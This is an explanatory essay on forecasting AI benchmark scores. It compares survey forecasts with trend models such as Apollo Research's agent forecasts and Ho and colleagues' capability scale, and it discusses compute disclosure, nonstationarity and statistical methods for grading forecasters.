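Whether a forecast came before or after the last big jump in scores explains more than any of these factors. Minerva raised the MATH record from 7 to 50 percent on June 30, 2022, and Steinhardt made his good forecast 17 days later. In the first stage of the tournament, many superforecasters had apparently not taken Minerva into account, and their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55 percent. They raised it considerably in the final stage. With o3, the median forecast for FrontierMath went from 30 points too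 low to 10 points too high within weeks. In both years, the question was much easier for people who answered after the jump, even though the wording and deadline were the same.

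## Benchmark forecasts from statistical trends and how they did

Respondents to these surveys could weigh the evidence however they liked, so nobody can rerun their judgement from an earlier date to test it. A statistical trend can be tested this way, much as Katz and colleagues tested their random forest. Researchers fix a procedure, fit it without data from the newest AI models, and compare its predictions with the scores those models got.

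### From a date to a score

The student's straight line rose by about eight points every four months, so it would pass 100 percent within two years. Two-step methods avoid impossible scores. The first step predicts a general measure of capability, which has no maximum, from a model's release date or its training compute. The second step turns that capability into a score on one benchmark, using an S-shaped curve:

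Score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When the two are equal, the score is 50 percent. The number a sets how steeply the score rises with capability. The curve is nearly flat at the bottom, where almost every problem is too hard for the model, and at the top, where few problems are left to solve. The log-odds of the score equal a × (C − D), which is a straight line in C.

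Suppose the best model today has a capability of 2.0, and a benchmark has a difficulty of 2.5 and a steepness of 3. The table shows the forecasts if capability grows by 0.5 units a year, slightly less, or slightly more.

| Years from now | Growth of 0.4 a year | Growth of 0.5 a year | Growth of 0.6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 1 | 43% | 50% | 57% |
| 2 | 71% | 82% | 89% |
| 3 | 89% | 95% | 98% |

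In the middle column, the same half-unit of capability adds 32 points in each of the first two years but only 13 in the third. The ceiling also makes errors from the first step harder to see. The slow and fast forecasts are 18 points apart after two years and 9 points apart after three, even though the gap in capability has grown.

The second step can fail even when the first is right. Suppose the best model scores 2 percent on a new benchmark. That score fits both a curve with a steepness of 3 and one with a steepness of 2 and a higher difficulty. If capability then rises by 1.3 units, the first curve predicts 50 percent and the second predicts 21 percent. FrontierMath was in this position in late 2024, when the best known score was 2 percent.

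Developers have the best data for such forecasts, because they know how they trained each model. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described a forecast it had recorded before training finished. It had tested smaller models, trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, on short programming problems from a benchmark called HumanEval, and extended the trend to GPT-4. The forecast was accurate for most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI published the forecast and the result together, so outsiders could not verify that the forecast came first.

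Outsiders then tried to find similar trends in public models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) summarises this work. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a few underlying factors explained most of the differences between models' benchmark scores. Within some model families, these factors rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Owen found that year that compute predicted benchmark scores moderately well, and Schaeffer and colleagues later showed that the result depends on how a benchmark marks the answers.

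### Apollo Research's forecast for early 2026

In February 2025 the AI safety organisation Apollo Research used a two-step trend to forecast how well AI agents would do about a year later. Agents combine a language model with software, often called a scaffold, that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. Apollo Research compared six methods. Each started from either the release date or the training compute, and took one of three routes to the benchmark score:

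- straight to the score, in one step
- through the model's Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess, based here on people's choices between two models' answers
- through the first principal component, a weighted mix of benchmark scores that captures as much of the difference between models as a single number can

Apollo Research backtested the methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard. It then chose the method that predicts Elo rating from release date and benchmark score from Elo rating, which had been competitive with the others. This method is practical because every released model has a release date, while many have no public compute figure. But the leaderboard mostly used exam-style questions, and the forecasts were for agents doing long tasks in software, computer security and AI research. The backtest therefore checked the general approach more than the curves used for those tasks.

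The main forecasts were for SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software projects. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted that at the beginning of 2026, general agents with little work put into their scaffolds would score 54 percent and the best agents would score 87 percent. It used the same procedure to forecast scores on Cybench and RE-Bench.

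The 87 percent forecast is easier to score. *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of developer-reported results on There's AI For That, gives these dates for its three highest scores.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 87.6% |

On January 1 the trend forecast was 6.1 points too high, and the record passed it three and a half months later. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey were 7.1 points too high on the same benchmark, and a forecast of no change from o3's announced score would have missed by 9.2 points. The trend did somewhat better than either, but this is a single outcome.

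The forecast was too high, which is surprising because Apollo Research had warned that its method ignored recent gains from letting models use more computing power on each answer. Some members of the team therefore thought the forecasts were too low. One possible explanation is that the curve in the formula above rises to 100 percent, while a benchmark with faulty problems has a lower ceiling. If 5 to 10 percent of SWE-bench Verified is faulty, as the estimates cited by Epoch AI suggest, the ceiling is between 90 and 95 percent. Scaling the curve to a ceiling of 93 percent lowers the forecast from 87 to 80.9, which was the score in November. This calculation was made with the score already known, and refitting the curve with the lower ceiling would change its shape. Still, it shows that a small, checkable mistake in the second step could account for the whole error.

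The 54 percent forecast was for a general agent with a simple scaffold, so the developers' own results don't settle it, because companies have every reason to get the most out of their models. Results from an independent tester with one standard setup would be a closer match, provided the setup stayed the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* covers 484 of the 500 problems and carries a notice that the scaffold was "significantly upgraded" in February 2026. Scores from after the upgrade reflect a better scaffold as well as a better model, while the forecast was specifically about agents with a simple scaffold.

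Tests that limit how much computing power an agent can use raise the same difficulty. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that raising the limit changed both the agents' measured capability and how fast the best models seemed to improve. A trend fitted to tests with a low limit forecasts future results under that limit. If testers later raise it, the forecast will look too low even if progress has kept to the trend.

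### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated capability from benchmark scores alone, without the steady supply of human votes that Elo ratings need. They used the S-curve formula above and had a computer search for the capability, difficulty and steepness values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

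The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model A was tested only on an easy benchmark, model C only on a hard one, and model B on both. B's two scores show how much harder the hard benchmark is, which puts A and C on a common scale. The zero point is arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65.

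The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times with randomly chosen sets of benchmarks and got a median of 0.54, so the result doesn't depend on any single benchmark. They also checked whether developers' efforts to raise particular scores had inflated the scale. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks that leading companies report than on ones they don't. That difference equals two or three months of progress and could easily be due to chance.

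A single number for general capability leaves out some differences between models. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability implied and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did better than expected on GeoBench. A forecast of the best SWE-bench Verified score therefore depends partly on which company is ahead. Ho and colleagues also think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores so far lie on the flat lower part of the curve. That error would make forecasts for new benchmarks too low, which is also how people's forecasts most often missed.

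Ho and colleagues ran one test of their trend as a forecast, extending the line from the start of September 2024. It slightly underestimated the best models of the following year. They deliberately chose a hard date, just before the first reasoning models, and every model that set a record after that October was a reasoning model. A stricter backtest would also estimate the scale using only scores published before September 2024, because later models' results affect the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks that earlier models took.

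Their projection to October 2028 is a capability of about 4.4 units. To make such numbers easier to interpret, they related capability to METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time:

Time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula fit the measured time horizons fairly well, explaining 85 percent of the variation in their logarithms. Ho and colleagues translate the 2028 projection as 17 weeks, but putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 weeks of working around the clock. Anyone scoring the 2028 forecast will have to decide which version to use, as with the misdrawn graph in *AI 2027*.

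The forecast for 2026 can already be compared with results. Working back from 4.4 units at 0.55 units a year gives a predicted capability of 2.93 for February 2026 and 3.07 for May. The table converts these into hours and adds a "no change" forecast, based on the longest time horizon METR had measured by mid-January. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what METR could measure with its existing tasks.

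| Model | METR result | Trend | "No change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 8.6 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May 2026) | at least 16 hours | 14 hours | 4.8 hours |

The trend forecast was too low both times but much closer than "no change". METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 easily includes the trend forecast. Part of the shortfall may come from the change of benchmark version, since Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to METR's older figures, and version 1.1 raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55 percent. Raising the trend forecasts by the same percentage would bring them to about 13 and 22 hours. The first would then be slightly too high, and the second couldn't be scored, because "at least 16 hours" is compatible with 22.

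Two models from one company within about three months are also weak evidence, since whatever made the first one good probably helped the second. The rate of 0.55 units a year is an average of two quite different rates. When Ho and colleagues allowed the growth rate to change once, the best fit had capability growing by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterward. A forecaster using only the later rate would have projected about 0.4 units more by October 2028, or nine months of progress at the average rate.

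### Forecasts that need to know the compute

A trend based on release dates assumes that each year will bring roughly as much progress as the last. A trend based on compute could do better, because a forecaster who knows that developers are about to raise or cut their spending can adjust the prediction. But outsiders rarely know how much compute went into a closed model, as Costa's audit found.

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including some that were the most capable available. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, added that public estimates of its compute had typically been too high and that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in capability. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026),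 Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. A reply to that post pointed out that the largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

How much these errors matter depends on whether they are constant. Ho and colleagues write the relationship between compute and capability as

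C = k ln(F) + b

where F is the number of operations used in training and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimate k at 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Suppose public estimates for every model, past and future, are three times too high. The fitted b will then be 0.18 too low for all of them, the two errors cancel, and the forecasts stay the same. If estimates are right for old models and three times too high for new ones, the forecaster will think that developers needed more compute for their recent gains than they really did, and will underestimate the algorithms.

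The equation can be badly wrong about a single model. Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and used about a fifth of the compute. With equally good algorithms, GPT-5 should have been 0.27 units less capable. Grok 4 scored 2.51, so the forecast for GPT-5 was 2.24, but it scored 2.65. The error of 0.41 units equals about nine months of progress by the best models. Either OpenAI had much better algorithms or the compute estimates were wrong, and an outsider can't tell which.

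This ambiguity affects forecasts of what will happen if spending on compute slows. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms alone add about 0.30 units a year. The remaining 0.25 of the yearly 0.55 units would come from training compute, growing about 4.5-fold a year. If compute had actually only doubled each year, it would have added 0.12 units by the same equation, leaving 0.43 for algorithms.

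| Assumed yearly growth in compute | Gain from compute | Gain from algorithms | Forecast if training compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 units a year |
| 2 times | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.43 units a year |

Algorithms account for 54 percent of progress in the first row and 79 percent in the second. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that the true share is perhaps 60 to 80 percent. The estimate of k is uncertain because it comes from three families of Llama models with four models in each. Depending on the family, algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 4 to 20 a year, with a full uncertainty range of 1 to 50.

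The last column of the table also assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without more compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume instead that spending on compute also produces better algorithms, because researchers need compute to test ideas. In their model, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grew at half its usual rate, a time horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every eight.

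Kaplan's statement that algorithms dominate doesn't refute this model, since he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company can use a lot of compute on experiments and then train a model with little. The disclosure therefore most weakens forecasts based on the compute of a single training run. Forecasts based on a company's total research compute may be less affected, but that figure is at least as hard for outsiders to get.

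Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to interpret, even when the total is known. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for the first stage of GPT-4o's training. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1 is 0.51 units more capable than GPT-4o, which is nearly a year of progress. According to their equation, 10 percent more compute should have raised capability by less than 0.02 units. As companies shift more of their budget to this kind of training, a curve fitted to older models may become less accurate.

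Developers could instead publish another input, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's loss figures and argued that loss is key to understanding how AI advances. Loss reflects the gains from both compute and algorithms in that first stage, so forecasts based on it wouldn't depend on compute estimates that may be secret or wrong. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after that stage, but it misses everything that reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists the approximate losses of four OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's own capability index.

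| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A forecaster with only the losses would have predicted the same capability for GPT-4o and o1 and ranked GPT-4.5 first. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Forecasters can't combine losses from different companies into one trend, because each company measures loss on its own private code.

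## Forecasting a process that keeps changing

Extending a trend works only while the future resembles the past in some way. The strongest form of resemblance is stationarity. A process is stationary if any run of outcomes is equally likely whatever the date:

P(y₁, …, yₖ) = P(y₁₊ₛ, …, yₖ₊ₛ) for every k and every s

Here y₁ to yₖ are k consecutive outcomes, and s is a number of steps forward in time. The outcomes of a stationary process can still vary and depend on one another. A court that reversed 65 percent of its cases in the long run would be stationary even if reversals came in streaks, as long as streaks were no more common in one decade than in another. The record score on a benchmark isn't stationary, because it keeps going up.

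### Four kinds of change

A base rate is how often an outcome happens overall, and it can shift just because the mix of cases changes. Suppose the Supreme Court reverses 40 percent of the rulings that the government won in the lower court and 75 percent of the rest. If the government's wins fall from half the docket to a quarter, the overall reversal rate rises from 57.5 to about 66 percent, even though the Court treats each kind of case as before. A model that uses the lower-court winner as an input adjusts automatically, while the accuracy of always predicting reversal rises with the reversal rate. Similarly, the share of new AI models scoring above 70 percent on a benchmark might fall because companies released more small, cheap models.

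The same inputs can also lead to different outcomes over time. Katz and colleagues give the shifting views of individual Justices as one reason the Court is hard to model. For AI, Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. A curve that predicts scores from compute and was fitted to last year's models will therefore underestimate a new model's score.

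A steady trend is easier to forecast. The Court's docket had about 150 cases a term between 1950 and 1990 and fewer than 90 afterward, and the capability of the best AI models rose by about 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale. If the yearly change is stationary, a forecaster can predict the change and add it to the latest value.

Forecasters get no such help with a sudden break. After President Franklin Roosevelt tried to add Justices to the Court in 1937, many of the sitting Justices left within a few years, and their past votes were no longer a guide to how the Court would vote. Minerva's jump from 7 to 50 percent on MATH was a break in the level of a benchmark score. A break can also change the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability began growing about twice as fast in April 2024.

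A process can change without making forecasts of it less accurate. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, a survey of methods for economists, shows that two changes can cancel out and leave a model as accurate as before. Accuracy can also vary when the forecasting rule stays the same. For example, someone who always predicts a country's average growth will do well in normal years and badly in recessions. Rossi therefore recommends tracking the forecasts' accuracy over time instead of testing whether the process has changed.

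### Two benchmarks at different speeds

Tier 4 is the hardest set of problems in FrontierMath. The best model solved about 5 percent of it in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8 percent on Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a score of 74.2 percent with tools in November 2026.

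| Benchmark | Change in score | Months | Gain in log-odds | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% to 97.6% | 14 | 6.65 | 0.48 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% to 74.2% | 22 | 3.50 | 0.16 |

A forecaster who applied the slower rate to FrontierMath Tier 4 would have predicted 33 percent for September 2026. Applying the faster rate to Humanity's Last Exam would have put the score at 74 percent after seven months instead of 22, and above 99.9 percent by November 2026.

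The two rates aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI revised Tier 4 before the 2026 score, so some of the gain may come from corrected problems. Humanity's Last Exam also lost questions after its first release, and the 2025 models answered without tools. Since tools usually help, a like-for-like comparison would probably put the rate on that exam below 0.16 and widen the gap. Log-odds also exaggerate small differences near the top of the scale. If GPT-6 Astra had scored 95 percent, the monthly rate on Tier 4 would be 0.42. None of these differences looks large enough to explain a threefold gap.

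The Supreme Court's behavior changes far more slowly than AI benchmark scores. Its reversal rate was 63 percent in the 35 terms before Katz and colleagues' study and 71.4 percent from OT2007 to OT2024. That is a rise of 0.38 in log-odds, less than FrontierMath Tier 4 scores gained in an average month.

### Three claims about one score

Someone might conclude from a forecaster's good score on last year's questions that she did well, that she did better than a baseline on the same questions, or that she will do well next year. Only the claim about next year requires an assumption about how stable the process is. Anyone can check the other two by arithmetic, however much the process changed, because the questions already have answers.

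The statistician A. Philip Dawid built an approach to forecasting on this idea and called it prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". According to *Prequential probability* (2009), his prequential principle is that a test of a forecaster should use only the forecasts and the outcomes, not the strategy that produced the forecasts. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) illustrates the principle with 2,820 forecasts that a Chicago weather forecaster made between 1972 and 1976. A reader can see that the forecasts were well calibrated without knowing how the forecaster made them or whether Chicago's climate was stable.

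A simple prequential test compares the number of events that happened with the number the forecasts implied:

Z = sum of (yᵢ − pᵢ) ÷ √(sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Here pᵢ is the stated probability, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Over many questions, Z will usually lie between −2 and 2 if the probabilities are right.

The same reasoning works for benchmark scores. Suppose a forecaster states a 75th percentile for each of ten results, and six of the results exceed it. If her percentiles are right, each result had a one-in-four chance of exceeding its percentile, given everything known when she made the forecast. The chance of six or more doing so is then 2 percent, whether scores were flat, rising or jumping. The test requires that she see each result before making the next forecast. If all ten results come from one new model, they are closer to a single test than to ten.

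*Prequential probability* describes the idea as a bet. A gambler starts with one dollar, bets against the forecaster at her stated odds, and can never lose more than that dollar. If her probabilities are right, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most one in 20. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls the principle "rather vague" and more of a "meta-principle".

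Calculating whether a forecaster outscored a baseline takes only arithmetic, but judging whether the difference was luck requires a statistical test. A common one, the Diebold-Mariano test, assumes stationarity. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) designed a method that makes no assumption about how the outcomes arise. It puts an interval around the average difference between two forecasters' expected scores. They compared the statistics website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The betting odds did better on average, but the interval excluded zero only after about 10,000 games.

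Avoiding assumptions takes a lot of data. The simplest interval of this general kind for the average difference between two Brier scores extends √(2 ln 40 ÷ n) on either side at 95 percent confidence, where n is the number of questions. For the 56 cases of October Term 2024, that is 0.36, while Stiglitz's model beat a constant forecast by only 0.04. Choe and Ramdas narrow the interval by measuring how much the differences vary, but a handful of benchmark questions would still be weak evidence of which forecaster is better.

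*Forecast evaluation tests* separates evaluating past forecasts from selecting a forecaster, because "in a changing world past performance may not indicate future performance". A claim about next year therefore assumes that the forecaster's accuracy, or her lead over the baseline, will carry over. It doesn't require benchmark scores to be stationary, so they can keep rising, and even rise faster, as long as that assumption holds.

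The prequential principle is less useful here, because a forecaster's method is good evidence about which changes would make her forecasts inaccurate. If the rate of improvement changes, a forecaster who extended a straight line will be wrong, but one who asked developers what they were about to release might not be.

### When the lead changes hands

One way to judge whether a lead will last is to check whether it has lasted so far. Giacomini and Rossi (2007), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, proposed a fluctuation test for this. Let d be the baseline's loss minus the forecaster's loss on each question, so that a positive d means the forecaster did better. The test takes a window of m questions in a row and calculates

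F = (sum of d in the window) ÷ (σ√m)

where σ measures how much chance moves d. It then slides the window along the record. If F ever crosses a boundary, the researcher rejects the idea that the two were equally good throughout. The boundaries are wider than for a single test, because looking at many windows gives chance more opportunities.

Suppose a forecaster beats the baseline by an average of 0.1 over 60 questions, then loses to it by an average of 0.1 over the next 60, and σ is 0.2. Her average lead is zero, so a test on the whole record finds no difference. But F is about 3.9 in the first half and −3.9 in the second, which matters to anyone choosing between her and the baseline for question 121.

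In an example from Rossi, forecasts of U.S. inflation by the Federal Reserve and by a panel of professional forecasters were too low in the 1970s and then too high for two decades after 1980. A standard test for bias over the whole period found none, with p-values of about 0.8, because the errors cancelled. The version with sliding windows found bias in both sets of forecasts. Averaging errors in forecasts of benchmark scores could hide the same problem if people underestimate progress before a jump and overestimate it afterward, as they did around the o3 announcement.

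On average, a model based on interest rates predicted changes in the pound-dollar exchange rate slightly less accurately than a forecast of no change. But comparing the two over sliding windows of time shows that the model did better in the mid-1980s and later lost its advantage. Economists call such temporary advantages "pockets of predictability", though Rossi warns that some may be flukes that researchers found by trying many predictors.

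Katz and colleagues' backtest covers 28,000 cases, which is enough for this kind of analysis, and a researcher would look for changes like their model's dip under the Roberts Court. The AI 2025 survey had five benchmark results, too few to fill one useful window. The test also describes only the past. It can show that a lead has disappeared, but even a lead that has been steady so far may disappear next term.

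### A guarantee for any sequence of outcomes

Nobody has to pick a single forecaster in advance. Suppose N people answer the same yes-or-no questions and an organiser gives them equal weights. After each result, the organiser multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what happened. The combined forecast is the weighted average of their probabilities. Under the log score, where lower is better,

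combined forecast's total − best forecaster's total ≤ ln N

The difference on the left is called regret. The bound holds because the log score measures the probability a forecaster gave to the whole record. The combined forecast gives the record the average of the N forecasters' probabilities, which is at least 1/N of the largest. The bound still holds if the outcomes follow a trend, change abruptly, or are chosen by someone trying to fool the forecasters.

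With four forecasters and 60 questions, the combined forecast's regret is at most 1.39 in total, or 0.023 per question. This bound holds for future questions without assuming that the process is stable, but it only limits how much worse the combined forecast does than the best of the four forecasters. If all four fail after a break, the combined forecast fails too.

A different forecaster may also be best after the break. The organiser can prepare for this by moving a small fraction of the weight between forecasters before every question, so that someone with a poor early record can recover. If the fraction is one in 60, the combined forecast will finish at most 7.6 points behind the best plan that switches forecasters once, or 0.13 a question. With only five questions and a fraction of one in five, the limit is 0.95 a question, which makes the guarantee worthless because answering 50 percent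 every time loses only 0.69 a question.

### After a break

A sceptic can object that a forecasting record earned before a trend changes is worthless afterwards. If a forecaster did well by extending the trend, her record shows that the trend continued, which everyone already knows. The people who most need a forecast want to know when the trend will change, and nobody can tell that from her record.

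The objection is strongest when a score jumps. A record of forecasting MATH scores near 7 percent was little help when Minerva reached 50 percent. A change in the rate of progress makes forecasts less accurate more gradually. For example, a forecaster might have predicted a score of 50 percent on a benchmark with a steepness of 3 by continuing to use the old growth rate of 0.35 units a year after April 2024, instead of the new rate of 0.69.

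| Time since the rate changed | Forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 52% |
| 3 months | 50% | 56% |
| 12 months | 50% | 73% |

Someone who forecasts three months ahead and updates each time could therefore keep a fairly good record through such a break. Forecasters can limit the errors a break causes in several other ways, but each has a drawback.

A forecaster can fit the model to only a short window of recent data. Katz and colleagues asked how much of the past is useful for predicting the future, and they chose ten terms for their baseline only by looking at the whole history. A short window also makes estimates noisier. If the Court's true reversal rate is 70 percent, the observed rate typically differs from it by about six points in a term of 60 cases and by about two points over ten such terms, just by chance.

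**Discounting old results.** Organisers can keep old results but shrink their weight by a constant factor with each new question, which limits how much evidence can build up. If the factor is λ, a long record counts as (1 + λ) ÷ (1 − λ) equally weighted results. Telling a sound 70 percent forecast from a poor 60 percent one takes the equivalent of 340 questions. That requires a λ of 0.994, at which a result loses half its weight after about 118 questions. The Court supplies that many in two terms, but a survey with five benchmark questions a year would take 24 years, so its record cannot be both recent and large enough to tell the two forecasts apart.

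A forecaster can make a conditional forecast, such as what a model will score if its developer uses ten times as much training compute. A wrong guess about how much compute the developer will use then doesn't count against her. But developers often keep that figure secret, and the forecast is void if the condition isn't met. The relation between compute and scores can also change, as it did when reasoning models appeared.

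Forecasters can allow for a break by widening their ranges, which gives more probability to surprising results. But forecasts with wider ranges get worse proper scores in every year without a break, because the ranges turn out wider than necessary. Forecasters also have to guess how much to widen them, since the data don't show how large the next break will be.

**Frequent rescoring.** Organisers can recheck the record after every result and respond if it deteriorates. Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would detect a sudden doubling in the growth rate of capability. In simulations with moderate noise, it took two to three months, but the method also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of the simulations that had none. On real scores, it estimated that growth sped up by a factor of 1.95 in 2024, just below its threshold of two. Repeated checks with an ordinary test will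 also eventually produce a false alarm. Choe and Ramdas designed their intervals to stay valid however often someone checks, but this makes them wider.

### Forecasts in simulated worlds

Nobody can replay history to learn whether a forecast was bad or unlucky. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having language models forecast events in computer simulations. In one simulation, five computer-controlled civilisations compete in the strategy game FreeCiv. The researchers paused eight games at turn 60 and gave 24 models a written report of each. The models gave percentiles for later quantities, such as how many technologies a civilisation would have. The researchers then ran each game forward 1,000 times from turn 60.

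At most 25 percent of outcomes should land above the 75th percentile of a calibrated forecast. Far more than 25 percent did, and the researchers found the same error when 28 models forecast measles outbreaks in U.S. states from historical case counts.

| Outcomes above the 75th percentile | Shortest horizon | Horizon with the highest share | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeCiv | 59% (30 turns ahead) | 69% (60 turns ahead) | 56% (150 turns ahead) |
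| Measles | 60% (2 weeks ahead) | 85% (12 weeks ahead) | 82% (20 weeks ahead) |

In FreeCiv, most of the quantities grow strongly after turn 60, and the models' forecasts did not rise enough. Each model's ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile should have contained 90 percent of outcomes, but they contained between 22 and 77 percent, depending on the model. Some of these misses happened because the whole range was too low, so widening it would have fixed only part of the problem.

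A simple baseline that added the changes seen in other games to the current value did much better, with an average excess loss of 0.070 compared with 0.402 for the best model. Knowing similar histories was enough to anticipate the growth. People who forecast AI progress have no other histories to consult, so their task is harder than the models' was.

The measles result is weaker evidence than it appears from the percentages alone. The researchers selected large outbreaks and used the full season's data to choose forecast dates before the peak, so cases were likely to rise after each forecast. Even a forecaster with sound judgement would have forecast too low without knowing about this selection. The researchers also noticed the error while checking several percentiles, after a different hypothesis had failed. They ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where possible, so the same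 models might do better with more reasoning.

The researchers also used the FreeCiv games to test conditional forecasts. After a model had given a probability, they told it one true fact about what happened later and asked again. When the fact mattered, the models adjusted their forecasts in the right direction between 86 and 94 percent of the time. But they often adjusted by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones.

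The models didn't always err in the same direction. An earlier paper also called *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) cites an analysis of forecasts of how much gold each civilisation would hold. For forecasts 180 to 210 turns ahead, about half the outcomes fell below the stated 10th percentile. Raising the upper percentiles would have improved many of the FreeCiv forecasts, but would not have helped these.

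## Whether the court test can be applied to benchmark forecasts

Grading benchmark forecasts the way researchers grade court predictions makes sense if five premises hold:

1. Forecasters fix their forecasts before the outcome exists and disclose what they knew.
2. Someone with no stake in the forecasts settles each outcome by a rule known in advance.
3. Comparable outcomes keep arriving, in large enough numbers to separate skill from luck.
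4. There is a credible baseline to beat.
5. A good past score makes a good future score more likely.

The first four conditions are enough for scoring past forecasts, and the fifth matters only for relying on someone's next forecast. The Supreme Court doesn't fully satisfy all five either.

### What forecasters knew and when

In 2002, Martin and colleagues posted every forecast before oral argument. FantasySCOTUS is looser because players can revise their predictions until the Court rules. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) analyzes the league's records using only each player's last prediction for each Justice. Some of those players had heard the oral argument, while others had made their predictions months before it.

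Benchmark forecasters can date their forecasts just as easily. If they don't want rivals to copy them, they can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of the forecast, and release the text after the deadline. Changing one digit in the text would change the code, so anyone can check that the text is the original. The forecaster should add random characters to the text before computing the code, or a rival could try every likely forecast until one produced the same code. A blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, can preserve the dates. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a test of AI forecasting agents, uses one.

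A timestamp proves when someone wrote a forecast but not what they knew. A developer's employees or outside testers may already have seen the new model's scores. Court forecasts have the same problem on a smaller scale, because the Justices vote in conference before the Court announces its decision.

Organisers can ask forecasters to declare any access to unreleased models and rank those who have it separately. Some forecasters may lie, but inside knowledge of one company's model helps only on questions whose answers depend on that model's score. A forecaster who does well on one company's releases and poorly on the rest would therefore stand out after a few rounds.

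### Who decides the answer

The Court rules without regard to who predicted what. Researchers still have to sort its rulings into reversals and affirmances, but they rarely disagree about who won. No single authority settles benchmark results, and a developer can even submit a different model from the one it releases. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives the example of Meta. The company entered a conversation-tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick on LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's preferences, but released a substantially different version to the public.

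Grading forecasts only requires a tester that doesn't care which forecaster wins. Testers may be less independent than a court, because they depend on developers for access and sometimes for money, but this matters less for grading forecasts than for drawing conclusions about AI from a score, where it matters a great deal. If a tester's methods inflate every model's score, all the forecasters face the same inflated number, and they can study the tester's past results and allow for it.

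The people who run the contest can also have a conflict of interest if they enter it. Eli Lifland chose the scoring method for the AI 2025 survey and decided how its questions resolved, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, according to AI Futures Project. Anonymity removes the temptation to use those decisions to look good in public. A simpler safeguard is for whoever resolves the questions not to forecast at all.

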